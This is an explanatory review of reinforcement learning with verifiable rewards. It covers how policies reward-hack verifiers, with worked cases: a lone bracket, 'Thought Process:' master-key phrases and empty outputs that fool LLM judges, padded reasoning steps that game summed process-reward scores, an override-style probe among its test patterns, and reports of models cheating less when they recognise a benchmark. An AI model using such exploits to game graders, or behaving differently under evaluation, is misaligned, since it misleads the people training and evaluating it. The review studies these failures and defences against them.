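# When adding a verifier makes reward hacking worse

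## Verifiers, reward hacking and the ways a second check enters the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, the model answers a mathematics problem, and a short program compares its answer with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs similar to those that earned a 1. The checking program is called the verifier, and the model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over the actions a learner might take, which for a language model are the texts it might write.

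Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward takes little compute and needs no human labelling, but it has turned out to be easier to game than researchers widely assumed.

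A verifier can be a rule that compares final answers, a suite of unit tests that runs a program, a proof checker such as Lean, or another language model that grades outputs (an LLM judge). It can also be a process reward model (PRM), which scores each intermediate step, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final result. All of these make mistakes, so developers commonly add a second verifier. This often helps, but sometimes the policy learns to satisfy the new check without doing the task, and the run may end up worse than it would have with the original reward.

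### How a verdict changes the policy

The standard RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G outputs, the verifier gives output *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm converts that reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

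The update raises the probability of outputs that scored above the group mean, which have a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Every token in an output has the same advantage (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026), so a lucky guess at the end of bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too. Clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. Many implementations drop the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

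If a group of eight answers contains two correct ones and the verifier makes no mistakes, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, the mean rises to 0.375, the three accepted answers get +1.29 each, and the other five get −0.77. The accepted wrong answer now has the same advantage as the two correct ones, whose advantage is smaller than before.

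If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is true even when all eight are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Such groups are common even with a correct verifier, which is one reason to want another source of score.

### Errors and reward hacking

The training reward is the score the policy receives, and the true reward is the score the designer intends. Researchers measure the true reward, where they can, with a more trusted source (the oracle), such as a fuller test suite or a stronger model. When the two rewards disagree about an output, the verifier has either accepted a wrong output (a false positive) or rejected a correct one (a false negative). For example, a rule that compares strings produces a false negative when the answer key has "1/2" and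 the policy writes "0.5". Which outputs count as wrong depends on what the designer intends. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer with invalid steps is a false positive.

Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends largely on what it tests. In the figures Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based mathematics checkers are almost always right when they accept (a precision of at least 0.99), but they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers, and 35 to 58% on general-science questions. Unit tests tend to accept too much, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. LLM judges usually accept too much as well. Cai and colleagues, one of the teams in Gupta and Joshi's survey, tested an LLM verifier and a rule checker on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The LLM verifier had a false-positive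 rate of 33.6%, while the rule checker had no false positives but rejected 10.4% of correct answers.

These rates don't measure whether the policy can learto trigger the errors, which matters more for training than the rates themselves. If a verifier errs whenever an output contains a certain phrase or format, the policy can learn to use it, whereas random errors offer no pattern to learn. An exploitable false positive is one that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The exploit surface is the set of wrong outputs that the reward would credit and that the policy could learn to produce.

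Reward hacking means raising the training reward through outputs that do not serve the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a long-known difficulty in designing training tasks. It is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

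There is also a theoretical reason to expect reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* that if two reward functions are not equivalent and neither is constant, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, provided the learner may adopt any policy, including randomised ones. Real training explores only a small part of that policy space, so the theorem shows that such changes are possible but not how often they occur.

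Some cheating rates are now available for released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ran 20 models through 25 agent scenarios and found cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7% after a line describing the environment as a benchmark was added to the prompt.

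### Fallback, veto and bonus

A developer who adds a check has to decide how to combine its verdict with that of the existing one. This choice matters at least as much as the new check's accuracy.

A fallback runs the added check only on outputs that the original check rejected, and rewards the ones that pass. An output therefore earns the reward if either check accepts it. Developers use fallbacks to reduce false negatives. TinyV, for example, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks only answers a rule checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. They note that the published results don't include its false-positive rate.

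A veto applies the added check to outputs that the original check accepted, and rewards only those that pass both. This is the natural choice against false positives. One system in the survey, JURY-RL, works without an answer key. It takes the answer that most of the group agrees on and accepts it only if a Lean proof confirms it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it scored about the same as training on the real answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison).

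A bonus adds the new check's score to the reward, so that

$$r = v + \lambda b$$

where *v* is the original verdict, *b* is the added score and λ is its weight. The bonus might pay for sound intermediate steps, or for tidy formatting. Either way the policy has a second thing to maximise, and it can collect the bonus on outputs that fail the original check. DeepMind (2020) reads the boat race in these terms: the points for targets were a shaping reward, meant to help the agent along the way, and they changed which behaviour was optimal. Shaping is safe when it is "potential-based", which roughly means that it pays for changes in some measure of progress. A boat that circles back then gives up whatever it gained on the way out.

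GRPO makes bonuses stronger than they look. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, so that the original verdict produces no update, and one of them picks up a bonus of 0.02. Its advantage is now +2.65. It would have had the same advantage if it had earned a full reward of 1 and the others nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A small λ is thus no protection on problems the policy cannot yet solve. (Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops that division, and the bonus then stays small.)

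To compare a fallback with a veto, suppose a rule checker and an LLM judge each grade 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones. The rule checker accepts 10 of the wrong answers and rejects 100 of the correct ones. The judge accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones. If their errors are independent, the judge also accepts 8% of the 10 wrong answers that the rule checker accepted, or 0.8 on average. The fallback therefore accepts 10 + 80 − 0.8, or about 89, wrong answers.

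| Reward | Wrong answers accepted, of 1,000 | Correct answers rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker alone | 10 | 100 |
| LLM judge alone | 80 | 50 |
| Fallback (either accepts) | 89 | 5 |
| Veto (both accept) | 1 | 145 |

Compared with the rule checker alone, the fallback accepts 95 more correct answers and 79 more wrong ones. The veto removes nearly all the false positives but also rejects another 45 correct answers.

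Youden's index, a common summary statistic, favours the fallback. The index is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, and when errors are random it measures how much of the learning signal survives. It is 0.89 for the rule checker alone, 0.85 for the veto and 0.91 for the fallback. The fallback is therefore a sensible choice if the judge's 80 mistakes have nothing in common, but if all 80 open with the same stock phrase, the policy can learn the phrase and push the number of false positives above 89.

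When the veto rejects a correct answer, that answer gets a negative advantage if any other answer in its group passes, so training pushes the policy away from it. Gupta and Joshi report that false negatives from ordinary rule checkers slow early learning and lower final accuracy. A shortage of legitimate reward can also encourage hacking. In a setting where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, Wu and Tang found that hacking took hold most readily when legitimate reward was hard to earn. A veto can never accept an output that the original check would have refused, but it can still make the remaining hacks more attractive relative to correct answers.

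Liao and colleagues offer a useful test of how much the method of combination matters. They also trained on majority answers, with a tool-based verifier that had a precision of only 25 to 39%. Using its verdicts to weight the votes produced policies that beat plain majority-vote training on all 15 pairs of model and benchmark, but using the same verifier as a hard filter hurt performance.

Assuming independence is optimistic. Kohli found that nine frontier LLM judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge in the invented example accepted all 10 of the wrong answers that fooled the rule checker, the veto would let all 10 through and still reject correct answers. The fallback would let through 80 wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 89 under independence.

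### What "worse" means, and how to show it

The claim that an added check made reward hacking worse could mean that the policy's true performance is lower than it would have been without the check, or that a larger share of its outputs are hacks. One can happen without the other. Suppose a policy genuinely solves 60% of its tasks and hacks 5% without the check, but solves 65% and hacks 15% with it. The check has improved true performance while tripling the rate of hacking. Whether it is worth adding depends on what happens to the hacked outputs afterwards, and it probably isn't if they are patches to software that people use.

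The remaining possibility is that hacking becomes harder to detect. Liu and colleagues trained policies against LLM judges and used a separate "gold" judge as the oracle. Policies hacked judges that did not reason before grading, regardless of the judge's size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned outputs that also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, which could be mistaken for success. A fall in detected hacking is therefore weak evidence that the added check worked, unless the detector is independent of whatever the policy trained against.

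To blame the added check for any of these outcomes, one needs to compare the run with the same training without the check. Policies hack single verifiers too, so a run that went wrong with two checks might have gone just as wrong with one. Crediting the check with an improvement requires the same comparison. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from the same training or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but anyone who had added a useless check to that Qwen model's training and looked only at the accuracy before and after would have concluded that the check worked.

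A case with no comparison run can still show that the policy gamed the added check, but not that training would have gone better without that check.

The two runs need the same starting model, data and number of steps, and the same oracle has to grade both. One run of each is often too few. When Li and colleagues trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 random seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, so a single pair of runs could have supported either conclusion. Gupta and Joshi also ask for results on more than one family of models, which the field mostly lacks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

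## Mathematics: a language model added to check final answers

In mathematics, the answers are known, and the rule checker's main fault is that it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Adding a language model that can recognize π/4 and 45° as the same angle should fix this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model in this role, before and after fine-tuning it for the job. The original model improved training. The fine-tuned model was more accurate on test data, but the policy learned to make it accept wrong answers by using a single bracket.

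### A fallback for rejected answers

Huang and colleagues first measured how often rule checkers miss correct answers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected two answers to each from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then ran three popular rule checkers on the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. The checkers missed 7 to 14% of correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi's figures for mathematics come from this test. Hugging Face's checker, which can parse mathematical notation, was at the better end of that range, and the researchers used it in training.

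Rules miss correct answers more often as models improve, because only the stronger models solve the harder problems, whose answers the rules often grade incorrectly. On a set of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the Hugging Face checker missed 53% of correct answers. Rules can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a chain of rule checks that accepts any answer off by one when the number in the answer key is 10,000 or more.

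The fallback was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that compared each answer the rule checker rejected with the answer key, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It received only the final answer, not the steps, which a process reward model would score. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier instruction training. The researchers trained it with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, using eight answers per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. For the oracle, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. They also trained the same policy with the rule checker alone, so this case has a proper comparison run.

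Before training, the policy averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. The rule checker alone took it to 55.0%, and the rule checker with the fallback took it to 57.3%, at the cost of 25.7% more training time. The training reward stayed close to the oracle's throughout. (TinyV, a fallback of about the same size, also helped.)

### A more accurate verifier, and a collapse

The researchers then tried to improve the fallback. They had the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer another 1,000 DeepscaleR problems and had GPT-4o label the answers. They sampled the 1.5B model's verdicts on these answers, kept the ones that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers the rule checker had rejected, the model's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, from 0.49 to 0.62.

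At about iteration 450 of the next run, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the oracle's. The oracle's reward later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Most exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters.

In one published example, the verifier accepted a single bracket as the answer to 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, for which the answer key had 0.3. In its reasoning, the verifier treated the bracket as the set {0.3} and concluded that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. It had the key in its prompt and had in effect completed the policy's answer itself. In another example, the policy's answer was gibberish, and the verifier copied it out and judged it equivalent to 2039191.

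Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, and on WebInstruct-Verified, the set with physics and finance questions. They also tried general-verifier, a 1.5B model that another team had trained to grade answers. The scores below are for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training data | Benchmark | Rules alone | With off-the-shelf fallback | With fine-tuned fallback | With general-verifier as fallback |
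|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Six mathematics sets | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics sets | 58.7 | – | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | – | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On DeepscaleR, the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned fallback was still slightly better than the best from rules alone, but further training produced a model that answers in brackets. On the other two datasets, even the best checkpoint with the fallback was worse than the best from rules alone. The training reward diverged from the oracle's at about step 400 of 700 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. Part of the loss may therefore come from the policy having fewer useful steps to improve before it went wrong.

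Each score comes from one run, and the WebInstruct-Verified result is noisier than it looks, because the gap between 41.4 and 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond is only 11 of 198 questions. But the policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier on all three datasets and general-verifier on none of them, which would be surprising if it were only chance. There is good evidence that this particular fallback made training worse, but much less evidence about why.

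### Why 98% precision looked safe

The rule checker and the fine-tuned fallback together had a precision of about 98%. That figure mostly reflects the rule checker, which made most of the acceptances. The fallback checks only the answers that the rules have rejected, to catch correct ones among them.

In an invented example with rates close to the measured ones, the rule checker accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, 4 of them wrongly, and passes the other 300 to the fallback. Of those 300, 17%, or 51, are correct. This share is based on the random baseline in Huang and colleagues' test, which had a precision of 0.17, because a verifier that guesses at random has a precision about equal to the share of correct answers. With the average precision and recall they measured, the results are roughly as follows.

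| | Rules alone | With off-the-shelf fallback | With fine-tuned fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 696 | 721 | 728 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Overall precision | 99.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Precision on the 300 rejected answers | – | 68% | 73% |

Either fallback quadruples the number of wrong answers that earn a reward, while overall precision drops by less than two points. An answer of "{" never matches the key, so it always goes to the fallback. As the policy writes more brackets during training, the rule checker accounts for a smaller share of the acceptances. Once every answer is a bracket, all acceptances come from the fallback, and all of them are wrong.

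Precision on the rejected answers is therefore a better measure of the fallback's reliability than overall precision. It was 0.73, so more than a quarter of the answers the fallback accepted were wrong before the policy had learned anything about it. But this measure would not have identified which verifier the policy would exploit. The off-the-shelf model had lower precision than the fine-tuned model, yet the policy did not exploit it. In the invented example, the two models accept the same number of wrong answers, and the fine-tuned model looks better in every other respect.

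The wrong answers in the test data were real attempts by competent models, which rarely if ever answer a mathematics problem with a lone bracket. The precision computed from them therefore doesn't measure how well the verifier rejects a lone bracket. The fine-tuning data had the same gap because it also consisted of real attempts, all by one strong model.

### Thirteen kinds of nonsense

Huang and colleagues tested how verifiers treat answers that no honest solver would write. They designed 13 patterns for such answers and tried each on 471 DeepscaleR problems. Some patterns, such as lone symbols and 1,000 random characters, came directly from the collapsed run. Others included the word "correct" repeated 20 times, HTML tags, instructions to ignore previous instructions, and claims that the answer is right because the writer has checked it. The table shows the share of attempts that a verifier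 accepted.

| Verifier | Average of 13 patterns | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Assurances with an explanation | Hacked as a fallback in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B | 12.3% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 18.8% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | Not tried |
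| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | Not tried |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tried |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | No |

Because the fine-tuned verifier accepts the symbol almost 30% of the time, a policy earns more reward by writing it than by attempting any problem it solves less often than that. This explains why the policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier, but not why it didn't hack the off-the-shelf model, which accepted the symbol 23.6% of the time. At that rate, the symbol would still have earned more reward than attempting a hard problem. Fine-tuning even halved the acceptance of gibberish, which was one of the two things the policy ended up writing.

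Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf model. That can't fully explain the difference, because the policy that exploited the fine-tuned model also started from Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt may also have mattered, since it differed between the two models along with the weights. The off-the-shelf model's prompt left out the problem and told the model to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the fine-tuned model's prompt included the problem and had no such warning. Chance could also have contributed, since a policy has to happen to produce a symbol that works before training can reinforce it.

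The clearest contrast in the table is between xVerify and the rest. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict directly, while the others are generative and write some text first. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why this might matter. Text written before a verdict can go wrong, as it did when the verifier's own text led it to read a bracket as {0.3}. And training a model only to tell right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore the style of the answer.

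They then trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the fallback. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's for 550 steps. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the policy reached 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for rules alone and 20.4% for the off-the-shelf fallback. This is encouraging, but it is one run, and xVerify-3B is also larger than the fine-tuned verifier and was trained on different data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skipping the reasoning from the effects of size and better training.

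### Judges that reward an opening phrase

A judge that gives its verdict without reasoning can still be fooled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B against the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. The judge read the question, the policy's solution and the reference answer, and output only YES or NO. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On about 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent this.

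The judge was the only source of reward, so this is not a case of an added check making things worse. But a fallback that sent rejected answers to this judge would have the same weakness. "Thought Process:" never matches an answer key, so a rule checker would always reject it and the fallback would always send it to the judge. If the judge could only veto answers that the rules had accepted, the phrase would earn nothing.

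Zhao and colleagues call such responses "master keys". They picked ten, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and the word for "solution" in three other languages. They submitted each key as the whole response to every question in five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general subjects. In the table, the worst case is the highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
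|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The worst case matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs only one response that reliably fools the verifier. The model general-verifier has one of the lowest averages in the table, yet it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of the questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

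GPT-4o's place in the table also matters for the fallback experiments, where it was the oracle. An oracle that sometimes accepts empty phrases would understate the amount of hacking. GPT-4o still detected the collapse, and the benchmark scores, which don't depend on it in the same way, fell too. But it is a little less certain that the runs that looked clean were free of hacking.

The two teams' results for large judges seem to conflict. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the nonsense answers in the 13-pattern test but 66.8% of the master keys. The most likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues included the question in the judge's prompt, while the 13-pattern test did not. When they removed the question, the same judge's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH.

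They hypothesize that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. The two match, so it outputs YES. This would also explain why the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave fewer false positives than those with 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5-billion model gave the fewest, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's little more than chance would predict. Leaving out the question is easy and works well for mathematics. It helps much less on open-ended questions, where the judge's average false-positive rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

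Making the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts had mixed effects. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the false-positive rate on one general-subject benchmark from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning before the verdict made some judges much easier to fool on arithmetic, which fits the argument for discriminative verifiers. However, the collapse onto "Thought Process:" happened with a judge that did no reasoning.

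### Retraining the judge

If the weakness comes from gaps in a judge's training data, filling them should help. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually describes what the solution will do. They labelled these fragments NO, added them to the original set and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. None of the ten master keys appeared in the new data.

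The retrained judge, Master-RM, accepted master keys 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It was no harsher on real answers. Its agreement with GPT-4o (kappa 0.91) matched that of an earlier judge trained from the same Qwen model on the 160,000 graded answers alone.

That earlier judge, which serves as a control, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1% and a worst case of 11.5%, compared with 12.6% and 31.0% for the Qwen model before any of this training. Ordinary grading data had therefore removed most of the false positives, and the truncated solutions removed most of the rest. Fine-tuning made this 7B judge harder to fool but the 1.5B fallback easier to fool, so fine-tuning does not by itself explain why the fallback got worse. The two models differ in size, amount of training data and whose answers they learned to grade, and nobody has tested which of these differences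 matters.

These tests used fixed strings. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained policies against the original and retrained versions of a judge, with ten random seeds for each. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, was again the only source of reward. Each run lasted 500 steps on 500 problems from MATH and produced 8,000 outputs. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs.

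They retrained the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in various untidy formats. The other half included ordinary wrong answers, short strings they had found to fool judges, and the same strings inside plausible solutions.

| | Original judge, MATH | Retrained judge, MATH | Original judge, GSM8K | Retrained judge, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, of 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
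| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct outputs | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The means for the original judge are far above the medians because a few runs went very badly. In the worst run, on GSM8K, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong outputs of 8,000. With the original judge, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. The policy had learned to write nothing, and Gupta and Joshi note that it settled into this within about 170 steps. Retraining cut the number of accepted empty outputs across both datasets from 11,594 to 74.

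The accuracy figures are rough because Li and colleagues counted an output as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so a wrong solution that happens to contain the right number would count. This scoring method can't explain the main result, since an empty output contains no numbers. The experiment also has no run with a rule checker, so it shows that a hardened judge is better than an unhardened one, but not that either is better than a rule checker.

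The retrained judge still accepted about 42 wrong outputs per run on MATH. In 2 of the 10 runs, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 words on average by the end, even though the judge rarely rewarded such short responses. The retrained judge was also less robust to new strings than the first tests suggested. In those tests, strings from other model families fooled the original judge on 98% of problems and the retrained one on 0.4%. In a later test with 3,954 new strings, at least one string fooled the retrained judge on about 10% of problems. The rate was about 12% for a second judge, Omni-Judge, after similar retraining.

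Omni-Judge also shows that such rates can poorly predict what happens in training. Before retraining, it accepted short strings that imitate chat formatting as correct answers to almost every problem. But when Li and colleagues trained the small policy against it, the run did not collapse. The policy never produced those strings, and Omni-Judge rejected the empty and garbled outputs that the policy did produce.

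A larger policy may be less prone to collapse, but the evidence is thin. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and the original Qwen3-30B judge, three runs on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger policy exploits the judge less. But these counts are close to the small policy's median of 168, and the difference is that none of the three runs collapsed. Even if half of all runs collapsed, three runs would all avoid collapse about one time in eight.

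They also used general-verifier as the only reward, and all five runs collapsed. About half of the outputs in each run were false positives. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and approved it, much as the fine-tuned fallback had turned a bracket into {0.3}. Huang and colleagues, however, had used general-verifier as a fallback on three datasets, and it worked well. Their policy was 14 times larger and could earn reward from the rule checker by solving problems, and their verifier saw an extracted answer instead of a whole solution. Any of these differences could explain the result, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

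## Mathematics: scores for each reasoning step added to the final-answer check

A rule checker that compares final answers offers little guidance on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong about two times in three, and the policy learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After a full pass through the training data with GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. Even when some answers are right, a final-answer check gives every step of an answer the same credit.

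A process reward model (PRM) could fix both problems, since its scores differ from step to step and from one wrong answer to another. PRMs were already good at choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used their PRM to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem and got 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote over the same answers and 42.4% for a single answer. Using step scores as a training reward has been much harder.

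The simplest way is to add up the step scores and pay the total as a bonus:

$$r = v + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the PRM's score for step *k*, *K* is the number of steps, and, as before, *v* is the verdict and λ is the weight. The policy controls *K*, so it can raise the reward by writing more steps.

In an early experiment with this formula, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5B model that began at 24.9% on MATH. Training with the outcome reward alone raised its score to 30.6%. With the PRM added, its score fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and it had learned to write long runs of tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The PRM's training labels may have been part of the problem. They were generated automatically and marked a step as correct if another model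 could still reach the right answer from there in at least one of eight attempts, so a step that does nothing passes easily.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself. In reinforcement learning, a step usually gets credit for all the rewards from that point on, so the credit for step *t* of an *n*-step answer is

$$G_t = s_t + s_{t+1} + \dots + s_n$$

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives 0.6 to each step of a ten-step filler solution and 0.9 to each step of a sound three-step solution. If the step scores are added up, without the discount that some versions apply to later rewards, the filler gets 6.0 and the sound solution 2.7, so training favours the filler. If a solution is scored by its worst step instead, the filler gets 0.6 and the sound solution 0.9, so training favours the sound solution.

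Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. To do this without rewriting the training code, they rescale the scores first:

$$s_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\, s_i$$

With a small temperature *T*, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the rescaled scores is close to that score. For example, at the temperature they used, 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1.9 before rescaling and 0.1005 afterwards.

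Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,000 problems in several runs with different rewards, including a comparison run that used only the outcome reward. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Problems with an answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 39.5% |
| Outcome only | All | 48.3% |
| PRM, sum | None | About 30% at step 80 |
| PRM, sum, plus outcome | 10% | About 30% at step 80 |
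| PRM, minimum | None | 49.3% |
| PRM, minimum, plus outcome | 10% | 53.3% |

Both runs that used the sum collapsed at step 25 and ended up worse than the untrained model. This is strong evidence against the sum, at least with this PRM and these settings.

The evidence that the minimum beats the outcome reward is weaker. Of the 5-point gain in the last row, 4.5 points come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The other two models they trained also did better with the combination, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the gain is probably real but smaller than it looks. These scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show later failures. In the run with the PRM alone and the minimum, the PRM's reward went up at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

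### Three hacks and their causes

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacks they saw into three kinds.

In the first, the policy thinks about the problem without solving it. Asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. This happens because the step scores are summed. Planning steps are hard to get wrong, so the PRM scores them highly, while steps that calculate something are sometimes wrong and score badly. One answer in the training data opened with three planning steps and then made mistakes in the solution. Summing the step scores made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, so the policy learned to plan and then stop. Using the minimum step score instead made every step less likely, most of all the first wrong one.

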